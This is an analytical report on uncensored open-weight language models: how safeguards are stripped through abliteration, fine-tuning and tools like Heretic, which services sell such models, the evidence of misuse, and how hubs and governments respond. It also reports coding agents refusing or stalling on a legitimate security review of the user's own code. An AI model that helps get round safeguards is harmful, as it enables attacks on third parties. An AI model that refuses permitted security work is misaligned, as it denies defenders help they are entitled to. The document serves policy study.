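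Each participant should get at least two assignments, one for which a suitable altered model is already available to download and one for which none exists. If the agent group did better only on the second, agents would mainly be helping with unusual models. Someone who doesn't know which group produced each model should then test whether the habit is gone and whether the model still answers other questions as well as before.

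If 30 percent succeeded with a guide and 60 percent with an agent, the study would need about 40 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the agent raised success only to 45 percent, it would need about 160 per group. The study would also have to be done quickly, because at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, agents could handle tasks ten times as long after a year.

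The researchers should also keep the full record of each session, because success rates alone wouldn't show whether the participant or the agent solved the problems. They should count how often a participant had to correct the agent, and note whether doing so took technical knowledge or only persistence. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts, which could make this practical for hundreds of sessions.

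## 2023 to 2026: applications, paid services and their users

People who only want to ask an uncensored model questions don't need an agent or a model file if somebody else runs the model for them. The simplest example is a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The user types a message in an app they already have, and Telegram passes it to a program on the bot operator's computer. That program adds standing instructions, such as a character to play, and sends the whole text to the model. The reply comes back the same way. The user never sees the weights, the file format or the chat template, and may not know they are using an open-weight model.

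Websites do much the same through a browser and an account. Other services offer an API, a connection through which a developer's own software sends prompts, and charge by the amount of text. Programs that run on the user's own computer fall between these services and a manual setup. 10a Labs describes some that tell the user to select an uncensored model from Ollama's catalogue during installation, so the model is still downloaded, but the user only chooses it from a list.

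Hosting saves far more effort with a model such as GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware, than with an eight-billion-parameter model, which a laptop can run after one command. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) observes that a service that removes the need for graphics processors and huge downloads also lowers the threshold for misuse. Customers give up control in return, because the operator can replace the model or close the service, and may be able to read their messages.

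### Two surveys of open-source applications

Two teams searched GitHub for applications that use uncensored models, and they reached very different conclusions about how many are malicious.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms | Model names, application terms, topic tags, known accounts | Names of models the team had already identified |
| Repositories found | 44,705 | 1,045 |
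| Applications kept | 1,643 | 229 |
| What qualified | Integrates, recommends or defaults to an uncensored model | Uses an uncensored model |
| Who judged | An AI classifier, in one pass | Two security professionals |
| Malicious | 411 (25%) | 14 (6%) |
| The rest | "Ambiguous" | Mostly benign |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. If a quarter of all such applications were malicious, a random sample of 229 would contain about 57 malicious ones, and finding only 14 would be practically impossible.

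Different definitions explain much of the gap between the two surveys. Lin and colleagues searched for four kinds of malicious service: sexual role-play, sexual storytelling, hacking and writing malicious code. They found 11 role-play applications, 3 storytelling applications and no hacking tools. 10a Labs defined "explicitly malicious" as designed for hacking, fraud, malware or "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", and separately counted 76 applications for sexual role-play and 16 for storytelling. Those 92 make up 5.6 percent of its total, close to the 6.1 percent that Lin and colleagues found, so the surveys roughly agree on how common sexual applications are but differ on the other categories.

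Cybersecurity tools may explain the difference. 10a Labs found 257 of them, 16 percent of its total, and 9 dedicated malware generators. At the same rate, Lin and colleagues' 229 applications would have included about 36 cybersecurity tools. The researchers may have found some and judged them benign, since a program that tests a company's defences with permission can look much like one that attacks without it. Their search may also have missed some, because it relied on model names, whereas 10a Labs also used 37 terms describing applications. They also finished before most of the growth in applications that 10a Labs recorded in late 2025.

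Even so, cybersecurity can't account for all of the 411. If 10a Labs had counted every cybersecurity tool, malware generator and sexual application as malicious, the total would be only 358. At least 53 must be something else, most likely general chatbots, which make up 37 percent of the applications. A chatbot advertised as answering anything could fit the last part of 10a Labs' definition, whereas Lin and colleagues did not treat uncensored chat as malicious in itself.

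10a Labs also had no category for harmless applications. Its "ambiguous" group of 1,232 covers anything that could serve both good and bad purposes, as most software can. Another 16 percent of the applications, for instance, process documents. It would be a mistake to add the two groups and call all 1,643 applications suspicious.

Lin and colleagues' individual judgements are probably more reliable than those of 10a Labs, which did not check whether reviewers agreed. Lin and colleagues' two reviewers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But they applied a questionable definition that counts erotic fiction for adults as malicious. They also classified a chatbot that imitates Hitler's speeches as sexual role-play. Neither study's percentage is a good estimate of the share of applications that exist mainly to hurt other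 people.

These figures don't measure use either. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each, and the sexual ones average 3.7. One GitHub user maintains two openly malicious hacking tools built on a Dolphin model, with 201 and 25 stars. Many of the rest may be hobby projects that hardly anyone but their makers has run.

### What the web services sell

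Lin and colleagues also studied websites, which reach people who don't use GitHub. They started with 853 AI applications from seven online directories and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They could identify the models behind only 65 of these, by reading settings pages and user discussions or by monitoring network traffic. Of those, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. If the share was the same among the other 123, about 150 of the 188 would use one, but sites that reveal their models may not be typical.

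Sexual role-play was the most common use, offered on 37 of the 52 sites. Fifteen sites offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered sexual storytelling. Some sites offered more than one of these. Two of the seven directories list only sexual chatbots, and the researchers included every application in them, so the sample overstates how much of the market is sexual.

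On 37 of the sites, customers could choose a closed model or one with its safeguards in place instead of an uncensored one. Eighteen sites sold credits, 19 sold subscriptions and 15 were free. Twenty-five sites, nearly half, used models whose licences forbid commercial use.

The study's opening summary refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", but its table lists only 57, made up of 43 websites and 14 GitHub projects. "Hundreds" seems to fit only the 281 applications that use uncensored models for any purpose.

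### From criminal forums to a commissioned model

Some of the first people to charge for uncensored models advertised to criminals. Sellers claimed that WormGPT and a similar service, NanoGPT, ran on GPT-J, an early base model from EleutherAI, but buyers had little way to check. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research on 212 malicious AI services, which found that some relied on jailbreak prompts instead, so a seller could charge for a "criminal" model that was really a commercial chatbot with a trick prompt added.

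Venice.ai sells its services openly, and 10a Labs calls it the most commercially developed service in its data. It offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its basic uncensored text model costs 20 cents per million input tokens (very roughly 750,000 English words), and a role-play version costs 50 cents.

Venice commissioned a model from the creator of Dolphin, who altered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model through fine-tuning and the same kind of weight editing as abliteration. Venice reports that the resulting model refuses 2.2 percent of requests. Hobbyists then made 73 repackaged copies, and 77 GitHub projects use either the model or Venice's API. These projects include ordinary chatbots, coding assistants and at least one clone of WormGPT. Venice also sells a version of a Chinese model altered with Heretic,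 a free tool for removing safeguards.

Companies and hobbyists therefore use each other's work. A company pays a well-known hobbyist for a model, other hobbyists convert it for home computers, and the company makes money from a tool that an independent developer released for free. People who don't want to pay Venice can download much the same thing.

### Abliteration.ai and its critics

Abliteration.ai, a Palo Alto company founded in 2025, markets its AI entirely on the absence of refusals, advertising that it "doesn't say no". On 31 August 2026 it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, which it presents as a tool for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. Two days later, Wright (2026) reported the launch and the reaction to it in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Pixel Magazine lists banks and other large organisations among the intended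 users.

The choice of base model drew attention because Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber exploits on its own. Pixel Magazine reported that, in Abliteration.ai's own tests, the altered version scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of work with software vulnerabilities. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 were still ahead on some tests in the company's table. The company says its method changes nothing except refusal, a stronger claim than the research supports, since Fafuła measured side effects in other abliterated models.

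Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in altered copies of leading models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found it "alarming" that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Wright called removing safeguards altogether a reckless way to deal with excessive refusals.

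A company spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. A hosted service can impose such limits on every customer, which nobody can do with a downloaded file, so what the company does allow is harder to excuse. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reports that TechCrunch found the service agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help grow a dangerous pathogen. A security tester might have a reason to ask for the password-stealing code, but growing a pathogen has nothing to do with testing computer systems, so the company could presumably refuse to help with it without losing the customers it says it wants.

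Abliteration.ai released the cheaper version on 23 October, days after the disclosure of serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. It based this version on a DeepSeek model and offered it to "defenders" who need strong cyber abilities. That week, the low price could help both defenders and anyone hoping to attack sites that hadn't installed the fix.

Wright (2026), in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argued that worries about altered Chinese models stem at least as much from the domestic contest for AI leadership as from safety concerns. This is a fair reason to be wary of closed-model companies that criticise their cheaper rivals, but it is a weaker answer to McGuire's complaint, which is about American companies.

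### What people lawfully want from these models

The best evidence on ordinary users concerns role-play. Lin and colleagues studied Muah.AI, a service that had more than 14,000 active users, judging by its server on the chat platform Discord. Membership costs $19.99 to $99.99 a month. The researchers say some of these applications appear to earn significant revenue, but they found only 183 accounts that mentioned paying for Muah.AI since September 2023. If all of them had paid for the cheapest tier at the same time, the service would have taken in about $3,700 a month. This is a minimum, since most customers have no reason to mention a purchase in public.

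Model descriptions suggest other kinds of demand. Among Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models, 807 have descriptions that mention unrestricted coding, 413 offensive cybersecurity and 390 medical advice or anatomy. Lin and colleagues list all three as "malicious functionalities" but also explain that these are professional subjects on which ordinary models often refuse. Uploaders choose the descriptions, so a label such as "medical" is weak evidence that any doctor or patient has used the model.

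Security specialists have given more detailed accounts of refusals. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that a system of AI agents had broken in and taken tens of thousands of automated actions. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the education company Coursera, describes this as an accidental attack by OpenAI. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that this didn't work. An analyst has to submit large amounts of real attack data, which a safeguard can misclassify as an attempt to carry out an attack.

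Ng had a similar experience with a much tamer task. He asked two coding agents, one running Claude Fable 5 and the other GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for security flaws in his team's own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help people check their own code, and reported that several security officers had expressed the same frustration.

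These are real problems for people trying to prevent harm. But Ng's team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, and Hugging Face also turned to GLM 5.2. Both are ordinary open-weight models, and neither account mentions removing their safeguards. The two cases therefore support access to open-weight models and more careful refusals by closed ones, but they are weak evidence that defenders need a model that never refuses.

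Such models would be easier to justify for authorised work that actually resembles an attack, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. An ordinary open-weight model might also refuse this. The alternative is to give vetted users more freedom, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used a restricted model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. That suits large organisations better than a small open-source team like Ng's, which is unlikely to be selected.

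### Posts, attempts and completed harm

Reports of criminal and extremist use tend to mix evidence of interest, attempted use and completed harm. A forum post can show interest, or just bragging. An attempted use means somebody asked a model for help with a crime. A completed harm requires a victim, and blaming the uncensored model also requires showing that it made a difference.

Most of the public evidence is online posts. NPR reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, which found the post, treats it as a claim. The post may describe a real attempt, but it doesn't show that the model answered correctly or that the person did anything further. The cybercrime forum user who got a recommendation for Heretic had asked how to get around a model's guardrails to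 use AI for scam calls, but NPR doesn't report that any calls followed.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) went further after its closed-door demonstration in April, stating that extremists are "increasingly turning to" uncensored models. It attributed the claim to research by NCITE, the counter-terrorism centre that gave the demonstration. NCITE follows extremists closely and may well be right about the trend, but "turning to" could mean anything from praising a model in a chat room to planning an attack with one, and those call for quite different responses.

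*Guardrails Under Test*, the CTC at West Point article on terrorist misuse, shows how models would respond to a terrorist's requests, and TechCrunch's test shows how one service would respond to a reporter's. Neither test shows who actually makes such requests.

There is firmer evidence that an armed group uses AI of some kind. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and day-to-day operations. This isn't by itself evidence about uncensored models, because a militant group can do plenty with an ordinary chatbot, which will seldom refuse to translate a message or plan a supply run.

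The most serious documented misuse of a service running uncensored models concerns child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues cite a report, based on data hacked from Muah.AI, that users had written prompts describing such abuse. The service had rules against this material and had begun to remove it, but some users reworded their prompts to get around the rules. Making this kind of material can itself be a crime, so an attempt is much closer to a completed harm than it is with explosives. It is uncertain how much the uncensored models contributed, since Muah.AI also offered mainstream models on its more expensive tiers.

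None of the other cases amounts to a completed harm. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence and to generate fake sexual images of children. Documented cases of harm therefore probably involve ordinary chatbots more often than uncensored models, but that comparison is misleading.

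### Why local use leaves so little evidence

Ordinary chatbots have far more users, and the companies that run them can keep records. Police can request those records, and the companies can report customers themselves. A model running on a home computer sends no data to anyone. The hub may record the download, but it can't track how the model is used afterwards. Sokhansanj's *AI Goes Off the Grid* therefore describes local models as invisible to regulators.

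Police who seize a computer may find the model and some saved conversations, unless the owner has deleted them. But police rarely have a reason to look. A victim of fraud sees only the message, which reads much the same whether a person, a mainstream chatbot or an uncensored model wrote it. Hosted services are easier to observe in principle, though only a hack revealed what Muah.AI's users were asking for. Abliteration.ai advertises that it retains neither prompts nor replies. If that is true, a hacker or a court could obtain little from it.

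A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much harm could go unnoticed. If local uncensored models contributed to 50 crimes in a year, and investigators had a 2 percent chance of recognising the model's part in each, the chance that they would recognise none is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. A year without a documented case would therefore be unsurprising. With 500 crimes, the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000, so a year with no documented cases would be good evidence against harm on that scale.

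The 2 percent would not apply to every crime. After a mass killing, investigators go through the attacker's devices for weeks and would probably find any local model. The lack of a known case is therefore fairly reassuring about large attacks so far, but hardly reassuring about scams, harassment or fake sexual images.

The same lack of records makes confident claims of danger hard to support. Several thousand uncensored models and tens of millions of downloads show that supply is plentiful, but most users may be writing erotic fiction or testing software. Those uses leave no trace either. People seldom publicly describe private conversations about their health or sex life, whereas journalists and counter-terrorism researchers look for alarming posts. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of users with criminal aims, and it probably also misses most of the crimes.

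Whenever police examine a suspect's computer, they could reduce the uncertainty by recording whether it holds a local model, whether that model refuses requests, and whether any saved conversations relate to the offence. The conversations matter most, because a fraudster may keep an uncensored model for reasons unrelated to fraud.

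## 2026: how model hubs and governments have responded

Nobody can recall a model once it is on a home computer, so attempts to limit uncensored models focus on the developers that train models, the hubs that host them and the services that run them. Hugging Face has the most influence over distribution because it hosts most of the known uncensored models and sets the rules for what may stay on its site.

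### Where Hugging Face draws the line

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025, according to the *Hugging Face Content Policy* page on ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms. The policy's clauses on hacking, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", but they don't mention refusals.

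Under this wording, whether an upload breaks the rule depends on its purpose. Uploading a model fine-tuned to write malware is a violation, but uploading a general chatbot that has stopped refusing probably isn't, even though it will also write malware if a user asks. Lin and colleagues read the policy more strictly and treat uploading any uncensored model as a violation. Stokel-Walker points out that removing safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing a model for attacks. That seems the better reading for most of these models, since many uploaders intend them for role-play.

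The policy's history helps explain the gap. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, covering both what users see and how content represents people's identities. This works well against fake sexual images of real people, who never agreed to them. It helps much less when someone uses an uncensored chatbot for fraud, because the user has agreed to see the output and the victim is neither the user nor a person the content depicts.

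One much stricter clause requires users, before uploading, to take steps to minimise the risk that their content "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". Most models that never refuse could be used this way, and removing refusals is hard to reconcile with minimising the risk. However, the clause may apply only in Australia, since ConductAtlas links it to Australian users and "pro-terror material" is a term from Australian online-safety rules. Hugging Face could also act without it. According to ConductAtlas, another clause lets the company moderate content outside the listed categories and states no criteria for doing so.

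GitHub, where developers publish removal tools and many of the applications, also considers a project's purpose. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* ban direct support for attacks that are causing harm, but only where the content had "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose" beforehand. *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans AI projects that encourage the creation of child abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and includes a project's marketing as evidence. Both policies would probably allow a removal tool that its developer presents as general research software.

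### What Hugging Face has removed

According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face lets people publish uncensored models and intervenes only after users report them. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the reporting feature and a "Not For All Audiences" tag warning of violent or sexual content. Lin and colleagues found that 16.5 percent of the uncensored models they studied, or about 1,900, carried a content flag. Those models were still online, so the figure measures labelling, not removal. Hugging Face's policy also allows a penalty between labelling and removal, which ConductAtlas quotes as "unranking the content".

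In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, behind a form asking users to accept conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Another uploader described a version of the model as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

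If the name was what mattered, an uploader can get round the rule by choosing a less explicit one. Fewer people would then find the model, because they search for these models by words in their names and descriptions, but its abilities would be unchanged.

Enforcement has been patchy even where the policy is clearer. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* gave the company a list of image and video models. Hugging Face removed some, left others up and didn't ban the prolific uploaders. A year later, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when given a plain prompt.

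Malware is easier to police because software can recognise it in a file. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public repositories in November and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available on Ollama. The account behind the largest campaign advertised its two models as "uncensored", so people looking for such models were among the targets.

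### What Nvidia's purchase has changed

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, promised that the hub would "remain an open platform" and keep supporting models "from every model builder". He listed safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but didn't mention the hub's content policy.

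ConductAtlas had recorded no change to that policy by its last capture on 21 October. The GLM-5.3 version was removed about a month after the announcement, but no public evidence connects the two. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the selection wide. It also has far more money for moderation, and more to lose from a scandal. Seven weeks without a policy change is too little evidence to tell which of these will matter more.

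### Why copies outlast the original

Deleting the original model doesn't affect repackaged copies, because each copy is a complete set of weights in someone else's account and runs without the original. 10a Labs compares such a removal to taking out "one node in a mirrored distribution graph". The copies are also in different formats and on different sites, and no single company controls them all.

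Removing a model's original files still has some effect, because most copies are quantized and nobody can recover the discarded precision from them. People who only want to chat won't notice the difference, but people who want to merge the model or train it further would rather have the full weights. A takedown therefore hinders model makers more than ordinary users, unless somebody has kept the original files.

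10a Labs illustrates persistence with the redistributor whose account disappeared after the survey, though it doesn't make clear whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. It states that the account's 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", but doesn't say how many survived. The example is slightly odd because those files were themselves downstream copies. They survive only where somebody downloaded them or another account had converted the same originals, which is likely for popular models and much less certain for obscure ones.

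### Whether redistributors are the narrowest point

Three accounts made 52 percent of the repackaged copies, so 10a Labs calls redistribution the "narrowest point" in the supply chain. More than a thousand producers are hard to police one by one, and action against a few redistributors would affect many more copies. The arithmetic is right, but the number of copies removed is a poor measure of how many models become unavailable.

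Suppose every copy has a 52 percent chance of belonging to one of the three accounts, whichever model it contains. If Hugging Face closed all three, a model with two copies would have a 27 percent chance (0.52 × 0.52) of losing both, and a model with three would have a 14 percent chance of losing them all. The most copied producer's original models each have more than nine copies, and a model with nine would have about a 1 in 360 chance of losing them all. Closing the accounts would therefore mostly remove models that few people had copied.

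Other people could also replace the missing copies. Assuming, for illustration, that each conversion takes an hour, one machine could redo the three accounts' roughly 4,200 copies in about six months, and ten could do it in under three weeks. The largest account's reputation and request system would take longer to rebuild. In the meantime, beginners would have more trouble telling a good copy from a broken or malicious one.

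Users have moved banned models to another site before. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, announced a ban on models that recreate real people, after pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. They had time to do this because Civitai had promised a short period before removal. Hugging Face was better known than Civitai, but people leaving Hugging Face would have to move to a smaller site and would probably lose more of the casual audience. Even so, a third of the uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' study were already on other hubs.

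Peer-to-peer sharing is the hardest to shut down because users send files to one another and no central site has to store them. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only BitTorrent site that, on 30 November 2026, listed 33 models, 23 of them abliterated, with a total size of about 936 gigabytes. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy, which rewards them for preserving the models most likely to disappear. The files in all 33 entries matched the originals on Hugging Face, so members can check that nobody has tampered with them.

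For now this site is a backup rather than a replacement for Hugging Face. The 30 source repositories were all still on Hugging Face the next day, and 23 models is less than 1 percent of the originals 10a Labs counted. New members need an invitation or an approved application, which would deter many beginners. A ban on the main hub could make such sites grow quickly, but getting a model would again take some of the effort that ready-made downloads had removed.

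The effect on lawful users depends on whether a hub removes whole accounts or individual models. 10a Labs reports that uncensored models make up 80 percent of the largest redistributor's output but only 6 percent of the third-largest's. The second figure looks too high, since 364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 models is 1.4 percent. Closing that account would remove well over 24,000 ordinary models along with a few hundred uncensored ones. Removing individual models avoids this but takes more work, and it would still affect novelists and security testers who use uncensored models legally.

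10a Labs' own data suggests that Ollama's registry is a narrower point of control for applications. One company could remove Dolphin, the model family that developers use most, from the registry in an afternoon. Developers could still load the file from elsewhere, but some working on weekend projects would probably use whichever model was still listed. This would reduce casual use more than determined misuse, and many casual users are doing nothing wrong.

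### What governments have done

After NCITE's demonstration to House members in April 2026, US Representative Andy Ogles said some of the software was available on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. The distinction affects policy because lawmakers can question a company with a published content policy, but not an anonymous forum.

An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also required a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Removing a model's refusals doesn't add to its cyber capabilities, and a review before release can't examine versions that other people make afterward. The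 framework could cover altered models indirectly if reviewers considered what a model would do without its safeguards.

An official assessment of Kimi K3, published jointly by the British and American AI institutes on 23 July, shows the difficulty. The model completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. But the institutes tested the version running on its developer's servers. On 27 July the developer published the weights, which allowed anybody with enough hardware to alter them.

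The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and somebody who modifies such a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold: the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, that took

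6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

and a third of this is 2.4 × 10^23. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^17 operations, or one 500,000th of the threshold. Abliteration takes less still. Even Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3, which used about 2,200 hours of GPU time, would come to roughly 8 × 10^21 operations at 10^15 a second. That is about a quarter of the lowest threshold in the guidelines, which applies when nobody can estimate the original's training compute.

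The threshold makes sense as a way to spare small companies paperwork when they adapt a model, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety, since removing refusals takes so little of it. The Act therefore puts the burden mainly on the original developer. A company whose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk even if it publishes the weights, so it has a legal reason to consider what others might do with them.

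China regulates AI services more than model files. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there. Under a 2024 technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of one set of test questions, which it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of another set, which it ought to answer. An abliterated Qwen model would fail the first test badly, so a company couldn't easily build a lawful public chatbot on it. The rules don't apply to a hobbyist abroad who alters the same weights. They also cover prohibited political speech, so a high refusal rate under them doesn't measure safety alone.

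### Proposals and the replies to them

Hubs could screen uploads instead of waiting for reports. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find models that break their rules, partly because they host so many models. Lin and colleagues say it takes ten minutes or more to install a single language model. At ten minutes each, one machine would need 62 years to install all 3.27 million public models, but a thousand machines could finish in about 23 days. Many of the models aren't chatbots, and the hub would mainly have to test new uploads, so a company of Nvidia's size could probably afford the screening.

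Deciding what to do with the results is harder. A model that answers every harmful request may have been abliterated, but it may also be a base model that was never trained to refuse, or a customer-service model that lost its refusals through harmless fine-tuning. Hugging Face's policy doesn't clearly ban any of them. Companies that sell training services could also screen jobs, but they would face the same false alarms, and abliteration doesn't require a training service.

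Tech Against Terrorism also argues that companies running models for others should have a duty to make proportionate checks on customers who use stripped models at scale. This would do nothing about small models on laptops, but it is more promising for a model like Kimi K3, which few people can run without renting machines. It would reduce privacy, since hosting companies that don't normally look at their customers' models would have to start. An operator could also avoid the checks by renting machines in a country without such a duty.

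The same organisation wants developers to try removing a model's safeguards before releasing its weights, and to publish the results. It knew of no major release whose developer had done so. Casper and colleagues name one partial exception, gpt-oss, for which OpenAI reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release. Both statements can be true if the organisation was referring only to abliteration.

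The result of the test may be predictable, because people have removed the safeguards of nearly every popular open model. Training meant to make safeguards harder to remove has done little to change this. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands of training examples, but outside testers typically break the defences within several hundred training steps. Even a model that withstood thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars more. The test is still useful if it makes a developer measure what the model can do once it stops refusing. Tech Against Terrorism suggests a limited release, or none, when a very capable model fails, but the developers least concerned about safety would be the least likely to follow that advice.

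Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge useful for biological weapons. One method needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team's attempt to filter gpt-oss's data was ineffective, so success seems to depend on how the filtering is done.

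Filtering works for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusing requests. It may also be impossible to filter out offensive hacking without defensive hacking, because both rely on much the same knowledge. A model that wasn't trained on a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook, though finding the right textbook takes some expertise. Of the four proposals, filtering seems the most useful against the worst biological misuse, but it is nearly irrelevant to scams or harassment, which require no rare knowledge.

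### Who gets to decide

Heretic's developer objects that restrictions would leave unrestricted models in the hands of the powerful. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, offer a more respectable version of this argument, counting decentralised power among the benefits of open weights. Huang makes a similar case for spreading AI leadership across companies and institutions. Lawful users also have practical reasons to object. Hugging Face, for example, had trouble with closed models after the July attack, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

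These are good arguments for publishing weights, but they don't show that a hub must host every altered version. They are stronger as objections to some of the remedies. Targeting the main distributors works only because a few companies and accounts control so much of the distribution. The largest hub's buyer also sells AI chips, so if governments rely on it to decide which models are too dangerous, they give it a say over its own customers' and competitors' products. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this problem. ConductAtlas notes that users can already take a disputed removal to a certified outside body.

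Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks, partly because whoever releases one loses control of it. Andy Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, would prefer something between models that developers control completely and models with almost no limits. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes both views. Under Arditi's approach, a security firm might get a model that discusses software flaws freely but still refuses to help grow a pathogen. That would address many of the legitimate complaints about refusals. But if the firm received the weights, it could remove the remaining safeguards as easily as any others, so the approach would do more to help honest users than to stop dishonest ones.
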